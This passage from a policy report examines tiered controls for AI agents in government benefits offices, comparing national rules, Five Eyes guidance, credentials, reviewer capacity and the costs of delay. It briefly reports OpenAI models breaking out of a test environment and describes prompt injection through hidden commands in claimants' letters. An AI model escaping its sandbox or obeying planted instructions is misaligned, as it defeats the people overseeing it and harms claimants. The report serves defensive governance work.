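Departments were slow to comply at first. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cites a newspaper's finding that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the national police had all assessed systems by August 2024. It is unclear how many systems still lack an assessment. The government had to draw on sources such as access-to-information requests and answers to Parliament to build its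 first public register of AI systems in 2025, which suggests that it had no complete list.

### "High-impact" AI in the United States

The White House budget office, OMB, set the current US rules in April 2025 in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo has a single category for risky uses, "high-impact" AI, which replaced the previous administration's multi-tier system, according to ML Strategies (2025). A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects interests such as civil rights, privacy, access to government programs, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government information.

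Agencies must do seven things for each high-impact use:

- Test it before deployment. If the agency can't see the model or code, it can send the service test questions and study the answers.
- Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it.
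- Monitor the system for harm and for changes in its behaviour or surroundings.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the AI function. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical work. The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

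Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards and let people opt out where possible. The exemption makes it easier to learn from a trial, but a claimant in a US pilot may have less protection than one in a Canadian pilot. The memo does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices.

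Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading breast exams, and pulled four others back from deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was not complete.

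Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not responded to FedScoop or posted an updated inventory before FedScoop published its article. One of Homeland Security's high-impact AI uses is an app that identifies people by matching their photographs against a database.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes only one, at an Energy Department laboratory, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024, so they could not easily blame their late compliance on the rules being new. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found that only about half had published the plans required under those earlier rules by the September 2024 deadline.

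### Australia and Singapore

Australia's policy on government AI relies heavily on responsibility and disclosure. Each agency must appoint an accountable official and publish a statement about its use of AI. Region (2026) reports that the statements have been mandatory since February 2025, and that agencies must review them every year, or sooner if their approach changes significantly.

The statements can be hard to find. Researchers working with Australia's information commissioner found only a few that a visitor could reach from an agency's landing page, according to ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*. The commissioner also reviewed 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only 17 percent disclosed that they did so, and for 74 percent the public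 information did not show whether they did. Some of the 74 percent may not automate any decisions, but outsiders can't tell. Outsiders also couldn't tell that an agent was in the wrong tier if the agency never published the tier.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, also considers who controls the other agents involved, which Canada's questionnaire and the US memo mostly leave out. It distinguishes settings where one organization governs every agent, where several organizations share a set of rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A benefits office can switch off its own agents. If claimants use agents to file applications, the office can refuse those agents' requests but can't inspect or correct the agents themselves.

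Singapore's cyber security agency issued an addendum on securing AI agents in October 2025. The addendum lists threats including identity spoofing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted agent. In January 2026, the country's media and technology regulator published a model governance framework for agentic AI.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 comes closest to a tiered regime for agents. It is advice, so an authorizing official has to turn it into binding conditions.

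The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would stop a benefits office from letting an agent open a claimant's file. But the agencies also describe safeguards for high-impact actions, and in their conclusion they treat low-risk work as a starting point while security practices and tests mature. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It said an agent's autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance improve. It also noted OpenAI had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards for that test.

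Under the guidance, an organization expands an agent's access and independence in phases. It keeps evaluating the agent and removes access after failures. An agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to move to riskier work by itself, change its own permissions or delegate work without approval. The organization should also keep earlier versions so it can return to one that behaved well.

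An agent's permissions need checking at every request, not just at start-up as in the guidance's customer-support scenario. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a central service that checks the agent's identity and authority each time it tries to do something. Once an officer closes a benefits case, for example, the service could deny the agent access to a file it was allowed to open an hour earlier.

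A person should approve any action that could do great harm or is hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that misjudged a payment as routine would also skip the check meant to catch the mistake.

For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve an action, and for high stakes, having a person approve it too. How much a second agent helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10 percent of bad payments, 1 percent get past both. If they run on the same model and misread the same invoices, the second agent may catch almost none of the bad payments the first one missed.

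### Agent identity and short-lived credentials

A payment system can enforce a tier only if it can identify which agent is making a request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of identity. In the benefits office, the model is the trained AI a vendor supplies. The agent is that model with the office's instructions and tools. The workload is one running copy of the agent on a particular server, and the delegated identity is the authority an officer has given it to work on a claim.

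Confusing an agent with its underlying model, or one copy of an agent with another, causes problems. If the vendor replaces the model, the agent may behave differently while keeping the same name and credentials. If ten copies share one key, auditors can't tell from the log which copy opened a file. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9 percent of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys.

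A short-lived credential works roughly as follows. When an officer opens a claim, the agent's software requests access from an identity service. The service checks that the request comes from approved software on an approved server, then issues a certificate that soon expires. A second service checks the officer's rights, the agent's tier and the claim number. If they match, the agent gets a token that opens only that file, for a few minutes. A thief who copies the token has little time to use it and can't open other files.

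This doesn't protect the office from a genuine agent that does the wrong thing. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a workload credential proves which process is running but not what it will do next. An agent that follows a command hidden in a claimant's letter still has a valid credential, and an attacker who keeps control of the agent can keep requesting new credentials. The office therefore also needs to limit what each credential allows.

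Methods for controlling delegation are less developed. An agent that passes work to another should give it no more authority than it has itself. OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another, handles a single handover well but has no way to manage a chain of them. If an officer's agent asks a document agent for help, and that agent calls a translation agent, the office may be unable to prove that the translation agent had the officer's permission.

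NIST is working on these problems. It started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of late April, the paper named five areas of focus but gave no implementation guidance. Agencies can already use short-lived workload credentials, which were the most mature of the tools the team reviewed.

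Even perfect technical identification of an agent would leave legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. An office should record the responsible official's name alongside the agent's credentials.

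### One benefits agent in three tiers

The example below applies these ideas to the benefits office, using invented limits. Letting an agent draft decisions or issue payments would go beyond the Five Eyes agencies' current advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

| | Reads guidance | Drafts a decision | Issues a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Published rules and staff manuals | One claimant's file while an officer has it open | Signed decisions and payment details |
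| Can change | Nothing | A draft that only the officer sees | The payment queue, up to $2,000 per payment and $50,000 a day |
| Credential | Read-only, renewed daily | For one file, expires when the officer closes it | For one payment, expires after five minutes |
| Human approval | None for each answer | An officer decides every claim | An officer has signed the decision; a second approves larger sums and new bank accounts |
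| Suspend if | It cites rules that do not exist or tries to open a claimant's file | Overrides rise sharply, or a hidden instruction changes a draft | Any payment does not match a signed decision |

The authorizing official would write all three sets of conditions into the system's authorization and decide when the agent can move to a higher tier. A good record at looking up rules is weak evidence that the agent can apply them to a person's medical history. Before officers use the agent's drafts in real decisions, the office could have it draft decisions on 3,000 current claims while officers decide the same claims without seeing its work. Staff would then examine each disagreement, since the officer may be wrong. If they found no serious mistakes by the agent, its true rate of serious mistakes on similar claims would probably be below 0.1 percent.

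Authorizing the agent to make payments requires different evidence. The office would first test the agent on a copy of the payment system, with cases that include duplicate requests and letters containing hidden commands. The office would then set a low daily payment limit and raise it only after staff had matched every payment to a signed decision.

Suspending an agent should be faster than promoting it to a higher tier. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If a payment did not match, the payment system could cut the agent's access at once but leave it able to read guidance while staff investigate. An agent should also return to the lowest tier when its model is replaced, until it passes the tests again. The office therefore needs advance notice of model changes, which FedRAMP's rules for cloud services do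 not always guarantee.

The office should also ask whether it needs an agent for payments. Once an officer has signed a decision with the amount and the account, an ordinary program can send the money without a language model. The Five Eyes agencies advise organizations to consider such alternatives for repetitive work. An agent might be more useful for resolving payments that a bank has rejected, because someone has to read messages and work out what went wrong.

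### Wrong tiers and pressure to classify down

If officers tend to accept an agent's drafts, letting it draft decisions may do more harm than letting it issue payments, even though issuing payments seems to belong in a stricter tier. A mistaken $500 payment costs the government $500, some of which it may recover, while a mistaken refusal could lead to a claimant losing their home. The office could reduce that risk by grading refusals separately, for instance by letting the agent draft approvals but not refusals.

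Agencies also have reasons to choose a lower tier than they should. In the US, a high-impact label means more testing and paperwork, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually. Around the April deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted those products from the high-impact requirements.

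These changes may have been right, since a general office assistant is often not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But their timing makes an independent check more important, and the agency makes the determination itself. OMB can ask to see the reasoning for uses it presumes to be high-impact, and agencies have to publish summaries of those determinations.

The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. An official quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) said overly cautious agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for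 Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without making the decision.

Canada's directive would cover the same tool, because it includes software that filters résumés or recommends an option to an officer. Departments therefore can't avoid an assessment just by having a person make the final decision. They must assess more tools that turn out to be harmless, though a Level I tool faces few requirements. Because Canada has four levels, a department also gains less by arguing that a tool belongs one level lower than a US agency gains by arguing that a tool falls outside the only category.

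By the personnel agency's reasoning, a benefits agent's drafts might be exempt from the high-impact rules because an officer reviews each one. That would be reasonable if officers had time to read the file and form their own view, but not if they only had time to click "approve", because the lower classification depends on independent review.

### Harmless steps that combine

Assigning each action to a tier separately can miss a danger that arises when actions are combined. Suppose one agent updates claimants' contact and bank details, which the office treats as clerical work, and another pays signed claims into the account on file. A thief uploads a forged letter asking for a change of account. The first agent makes the change and the second sends the money to the thief, both acting within their permissions.

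A limit on each payment may not help either. With a $2,000 limit and no daily total, a faulty agent could send 100 payments of $1,900 and lose $190,000 without anyone's approval. The daily limit of $50,000 in the example would stop it after 26 payments. Limits should also cover the combined payments of all agents that share a task, since ten agents with separate daily limits could send $500,000 a day.

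The office can reduce this risk by assigning tiers to combinations of permissions. If one agent can change an account and another can pay it, the pair should meet the conditions for payments. The Five Eyes agencies recommend separating the agents that read, coordinate and act, and clearly limiting what passes between them. In the example, a person checks every new bank account before any money goes to it, because the theft depends on money reaching a new account.

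This works best when one office runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organization can control. If the account change came from another department's agent, the benefits office would have to agree with that department on how to check such requests, or check them again itself.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable". After cuts to staff and contract support, he said, "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted agents to do the work and report back.

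Will reports that Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run alone only on a well-analysed and segmented network, with good risk management and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people involved. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences". An official from the National Nuclear Security Administration described using only particular models whose output the agency can trust and monitoring them continuously.

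Rojas's conditions make sense for work such as looking up rules, where having a person approve each answer would add little. They also limit the damage an attacker can do by taking over an agent. But they would not catch a wrongful refusal of benefits, because an agent that drafts refusals is using its permissions as intended. Someone has to read the case to see the mistake. Phogat is right that the agency remains responsible, but being responsible doesn't give it the staff to review every case.

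Suppose the benefits agent drafts 1,200 decisions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. The office would need 200 hours of review a day, or about 33 officers reviewing for six hours each. If it has only ten officers, they can spend three minutes on each draft, but the office would still record every decision as approved by a person.

Governments are likely to face this problem more often. Canada plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI while cutting its public service by 10 percent by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). AI may free some staff to review decisions, but only if departments keep people who know the work well enough to disagree with the AI.

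Checking a random sample takes less time, but its purpose is to estimate the error rate. A 5 percent sample of the 1,200 daily drafts would take ten hours a day to check. If 1 percent of the drafts were wrong, there would be 12 bad drafts a day, and the sample would contain an average of three of them every five days. Over a few months, the office would get a useful estimate, but most of the bad decisions would still reach claimants.

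The office could instead review every refusal in full and only a sample of approvals, since a refusal can do the claimant more harm. It could also add drafts with known errors to the queue to see how many its officers catch. If they miss half, the office should count the review as half as effective when it sets the agent's tier. And it could limit the agent's output to what its staff can review. Ten officers can properly review 360 drafts a day, so the other 840 claims would have to wait unless the office accepted a lighter check for the simplest ones.

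## What delay costs

When an agency waits to approve an AI tool, its staff keep doing work that the tool might have sped up, and the public may wait longer for services. Security teams may go without help against attackers, small companies may give up on selling to government, and some staff will use unapproved tools anyway. Only the lost staff time has enough data for a rough estimate in money, and nearly all of that data comes from chatbots and writing assistants, not agents.

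### What government trials found

Five of the six trials in the table tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI assistant to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The sixth, in Pennsylvania, tested ChatGPT Enterprise. The British figures come from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025), *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) and *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). The Australian figures come from *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024) and *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (Australian Treasury, 2025). The Pennsylvania figures come from *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025).

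| Trial | Scale | Method | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, cross-government | 20,000 licences, 7,115 survey replies | Users picked a range of minutes | 26 minutes a day |
| UK, Work and Pensions | 3,549 licences; 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users surveyed | Statistical comparison of the two groups | 19 minutes a day |
| UK, Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, 300 diaries | Users recorded each task and estimated its length without Copilot | 1.3 hours per document drafted, 0.2 hours per email |
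| Pennsylvania | 175 staff, of whom 136 gave feedback | Exit survey | 95 minutes a day |
| Australia, whole government | About 5,765 licences, 831 replies to the final survey | Users' estimates | Around an hour a day on a few tasks |
| Australian Treasury | 218 staff | Surveys and focus groups | Not measured |

Pennsylvania's figure is more than three times the British average, partly because of how the British survey worked. The Government Digital Service offered answers from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It used the midpoint of each range and counted the top answer as 60 minutes, so the average could not have reached 95.

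Pennsylvania's participants were also volunteers, and the state warns that they do not represent its workforce. They reported using ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saving 95 minutes, about a fifth of a working day. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports average savings of 30 to more than 60 minutes a day in a similar pilot.

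The British average may be too high as well, because people who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. If the licence holders who didn't answer saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. The true figure is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to correct for enthusiasm by also surveying staff without Copilot and adjusting for differences in job, grade and keenness on AI. Its estimate of 19 minutes is the best of the group, but it still relies on what staff reported. The department also gave out licences first come, first served, and had no measurements from before the trial.

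The Department for Business and Trade assigned about 30 percent of its Copilot licences at random and asked what happened to the output. If someone did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Multiplying the adjusted average for each kind of task by the number of those tasks gives a saving of about two hours a week for each person who kept a diary, or roughly 25 minutes a day.

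A more recent figure from Japan is similar. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports the Digital Agency's estimate that Gen-nai, its AI system for government staff, saves an average of 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes per working day.

These estimates agree surprisingly well, but they all rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. Both British departments also took part in the cross-government trial, so their results are not fully independent of it.

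To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Copilot users summarized reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They took longer to analyze data in Excel and did it worse. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those made without Copilot scored 5. In a survey, those eight minutes would count as time saved, even though someone would have to redo the slides. Eleven people are too few to show how large these effects are.

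Australian government staff were positive about Copilot, but only a third of participants in the whole-of-government trial used it daily, and up to 7 percent said it added time to some activities. At the Treasury, most participants used it no more than two or three times a week. The evaluators partly blamed the department's security restrictions, which made Copilot perform worse than AI tools staff had used elsewhere. An agency can therefore approve a tool quickly and still lose much of its benefit because of the conditions it attaches.

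### What agencies have measured about agents

Public agencies have published much less about agents. From August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months testing agents that operate a computer through its screen. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) reported the results in May:

- **Checking government websites.** The agent found faults that the testers had planted, including inactive pages and filler text.
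- **Testing chatbots for safety.** Agents ran large numbers of tests in several languages and greatly reduced the manual work, though they made some errors.
- **Applying for social assistance.** The agent guided applicants or social workers through complex forms, which could reduce the need for helplines and for staff to follow up on incomplete applications.

The agency's summary doesn't report how many hours or how much money the agent saved, so we can't use it to estimate the losses from delay. The results on the planted faults are still useful evidence because the testers knew the right answers and didn't have to rely on anyone's estimate of how much the agent had helped. The trial also revealed risks, most prominently indirect prompt injection.

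Some participants in Britain's cross-government trial tried Copilot's agents in late 2024. When answering questions from a folder of documents, the agents struggled to identify exactly which documents they had used. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence of how much time a current one would save. It still shows why an agency should measure the time staff spend checking an agent's work as well as the time the agent takes.

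### Why saved time is not output gained

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that Copilot's time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who used it. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data on it. Some users said they spent the saved time on more valuable work, but others attended training or took a lunchtime walk, so saving staff time does not always reduce a backlog of claims.

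In Australia, 40 percent of survey respondents said they had moved time to activities such as strategic planning and mentoring. That figure doesn't measure what share of the time became useful work. An office would need records of finished work, such as claims decided or invoices paid correctly, to measure that.

The benefits of AI are better documented in software development. Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* ran from November 2024 to February 2025, and its main analysis used 424 survey replies from British public-sector staff. Respondents reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, which also noted that they might have been too optimistic. The trial does not show how much more working software the government got.

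In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Increase |
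|---|---|
| Commits (sets of changes a developer records) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 30% |

The gain from faster coding shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Faster agents also give them more code to review. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

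The study leaves out most software that organizations write for their own use, which is much of what agencies write, and it measures quality only indirectly. The developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, which could bias the results, although the researchers matched them carefully and found no sign that adopters were already following a different trend. Estimates of the gains differ across studies. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 percent.

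Their model explains how a large gain at one stage can produce a small gain overall. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a benefits office where an agent drafts decisions and officers review them, a simple version with equal weights is:

*output = (½ × drafts⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)*

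The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Drafts and review both equal 1 before the office adopts the agent. If the agent doubles the number of drafts and the officers' review capacity stays the same, output rises by 21 percent, and even unlimited drafts would raise it by only 26 percent. If review capacity doubles along with drafts, output doubles.

The equal weights are an assumption, and an elasticity from software may not apply to benefits claims. But an agency that speeds up one step and doesn't have enough reviewers is likely to see the same pattern. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer's advice to look for "where people are spending too much of their time". If an office's claims mostly wait for a medical report, a faster drafting agent would change very little.

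### A formula for the cost of a day's delay

An agency can estimate the value of the staff time it loses by waiting:

*daily cost = active users × hours saved per user × hourly cost × share of saved time that becomes useful work*

Suppose 50,000 people would use a tool that saves each of them 26 minutes a day, an hour of their time costs $60, and a quarter of the saved time becomes useful work:

*50,000 × (26 ÷ 60) × $60 × 0.25 = $325,000 a day*

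Over 220 working days, this comes to $71.5 million. The inputs are not equally reliable:

- **50,000 users** is an assumed number, but a realistic one for a large government. Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to the 40,000 staff of its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- **26 minutes** comes from the British cross-government survey and is probably too high for an average licence holder.
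- **$60 an hour** is an assumption about the full cost of employing someone, including benefits and overheads.
- **One quarter** is also an assumption. None of the trials measured this share.

The last share matters most because it could plausibly take almost any value. The table shows how the cost of a year's delay changes with that share and with the time saved.

| Share that becomes useful work | 19 minutes a day | 26 minutes a day | 95 minutes a day |
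|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $52 million | $71.5 million | $261 million |
| 0.5 | $105 million | $143 million | $523 million |
| 0.75 | $157 million | $214.5 million | $784 million |
| 1 | $209 million | $286 million | $1,045 million |

The share would be near zero in an office where saved minutes are scattered through the day or work piles up at a later step, and near one in an office with a long queue and staff who can start the next case immediately. In the software study, releases rose by one sixth as much as commits. Using one sixth as the share would put the yearly cost at about $48 million, though the study's ratio and the share measure different things.

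All of these figures leave out the cost of the tool. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that Pennsylvania paid $108,000 for licences, training and support, or about $617 per participant. At that price, the tool would cost about $31 million for 50,000 users, and the net loss from a year's delay in the main example would fall to roughly $41 million. Some participants joined partway through the pilot, so a full year might cost more per person, but a large buyer could negotiate a lower price.

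The tool would pay for itself if about 11 percent of the saved time became useful work. The Australian Treasury used a different method and reached a similar result. It calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost of a Copilot licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks, a tenth of the weekly 130-minute saving that the British average implies. This low threshold helps explain why governments have bought these tools without proof that they increase output.

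The formula also gives the cost of a slow review. With 21 working days in a month, a 30-day final review at FedRAMP costs $6.8 million in the main example, while a review of more than a year, as in late 2024, costs at least $71.5 million. These figures cover only staff time and apply only if the agency is ready to use the tool the day it is approved. If the agency still has to train people or connect the tool to its records, a faster review saves less.

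When an agency estimates the cost of delaying an agent, it should count only what the agent would add to the tools its staff already have. If an approved chatbot saves each person 26 minutes a day and an agent would save 40, each person loses 14 minutes for every day of delay. With the other inputs unchanged, that time is worth $175,000 a day. The agency may get a better agent by waiting, but its staff will start learning to use agents later.

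### Services, suppliers and unsanctioned use

Staff time is a poor measure of what a delay costs the public. If an agent helps a benefits office decide a claim a month sooner, the office may save only $20 of an officer's time, but the claimant is paid a month earlier, when they need the money. The cost of waiting for such an agent could therefore be far higher than the cost calculated with the formula.

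Public-facing tools can also save people time, which government budgets don't record. In two pilots of a chatbot for Britain's main government website, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). To put a value on a delay, the government would need to know how many of those people would otherwise have called a helpline or given up, and how many would have acted on a wrong answer.

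Pennsylvania's pilot had one benefit that would not show up as minutes saved each day. Companies with state IT contracts had to comply with 93 policies totaling more than 500 pages, and staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. Staff might have done this without AI, but the shorter rules continue to help suppliers after the pilot ends. In the same report, a participant who asked ChatGPT about case law warned that its answers "were almost never correct".

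Slow approval is hardest on small suppliers. The lowest cost that providers reported to GAO for FedRAMP's traditional process was $300,000. A small company that expected $100,000 a year in profit from agencies would need three years to recover that, and it would have no federal income while it waited for approval. A large company can spread the cost over many more customers. The government also loses if the process deters a small company with a better or cheaper product, but nobody can count the companies that never applied.

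Moving fast can favour large suppliers too. Australia chose Copilot for its trial partly because agencies already had contracts with Microsoft and could start quickly, and some participants then worried about becoming dependent on one vendor. To help small companies, a government has to make the approval process cheaper and easier to enter, as FedRAMP 20x does by dropping the sponsor requirement, rather than just approve the incumbent's product sooner.

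If a fifth of the 50,000 staff already get the same help from chatbots on their own phones, the delay wastes a fifth less time. But this unsanctioned use means the government risks leaks of its documents without the contracts, logs or access limits that would come with an approved tool. An agency that counts only the lost time might conclude that its delay does little harm because so many people are breaking the rule.

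### Does delay weaken cyber defence?

The security argument for faster approval is that attackers do not need an ATO. If AI helps them find and exploit flaws faster, defenders who wait for approval could fall behind. CISA cited the prospect of faster attacks with AI as one reason for its shorter patching deadlines. AI companies add that the same models can help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim because it offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to public-sector security teams.

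Singapore's government is acting on a similar view. Its technology agency, GovTech, is developing an AI tool to run authorized attacks on about 2,000 government systems that hold citizens' data, according to BritCham Singapore's *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*. People can also run these penetration tests, but the work requires skilled staff, so an agency with many systems may test each one only occasionally.

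In the 2024 break-in through GeoServer, an AI agent could have kept the attackers out of both affected servers if it had helped the agency's staff find and fix them within ten days of the flaw's disclosure. A well-run patching team without AI could have done the same.

The alerts that staff there overlooked and Homeland Security analysts dismissed were a different problem. An agent that investigated every alert might have caught what they missed, but it might also have dismissed the activity as they did, or produced so many warnings that staff ignored them.

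The bottleneck in the software study could also appear in security. Suppose a team fixes 40 flaws a month and an AI tool raises the number it knows about from 50 to 500. The team is safer if the tool helps it choose the 40 most dangerous flaws to fix, or helps it write and test the repairs. Otherwise the team mostly gets a longer list of unfixed flaws, which an attacker could steal and use.

The argument is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly indirect. CISA's reasoning concerns what attackers may do, Anthropic's offer was days old in early December 2026, and GovTech was still building its tool. None of these measures how many intrusions a government would suffer by waiting. An agency could test part of the claim by planting known flaws in copies of its systems, as Singapore's testers did with web pages. It would give the copies to teams with and without an agent, then compare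 how many serious flaws each team found and fixed, how long they took, and how many false reports they had to check. To learn about real intrusions, it would need to follow many systems for much longer.

Until someone measures how much an AI security tool changes the chance of an intrusion, any estimate of what it costs to delay one depends on a guess. Suppose an intrusion costs an agency $50 million and the chance of one is 10 percent a year. If the tool would cut that chance to 8 percent, a year's delay costs $1 million on average. If it would cut the chance to 5 percent, the delay costs $2.5 million. But a security agent needs deep access to the systems it protects. If that access gave attackers a new way in and raised the chance to 11 percent, waiting a year would save the agency $500,000 on average.

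## What premature adoption costs

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each automated part of a benefits system before anyone had shown that the decisions were right. All three governments were still paying for the mistakes years after they came to light. None of the systems was an AI agent, but they are well-documented examples of the consequences of relying on software too early.

The main figures in the table come from SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) and the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains ministers' answers to the Dutch lower house.

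| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Spread a year's income evenly over the year | Decided fraud cases, often with no human check | Labelled parents as fraudsters and took back whole benefits |
| People | About 450,000 affected | About 40,000 wrongly accused | 43,753 recognized victims by the end of 2025 |
| Duration | 2015 to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | Several years, exposed in 2018 |
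| Bill | More than A$2.4 billion | $20 million settlement, on top of refunds | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, €11.3 billion budgeted |

### Robodebt

Robodebt was supposed to recover overpaid benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, it relied heavily on "income averaging". Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system could then demand back benefits they had been entitled to.

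Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly collected A$746 million from 381,000 people and later refunded it, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*. It also wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, reports that the scheme told 526,000 people to repay money they did not owe. The public inquiry, a royal commission, heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

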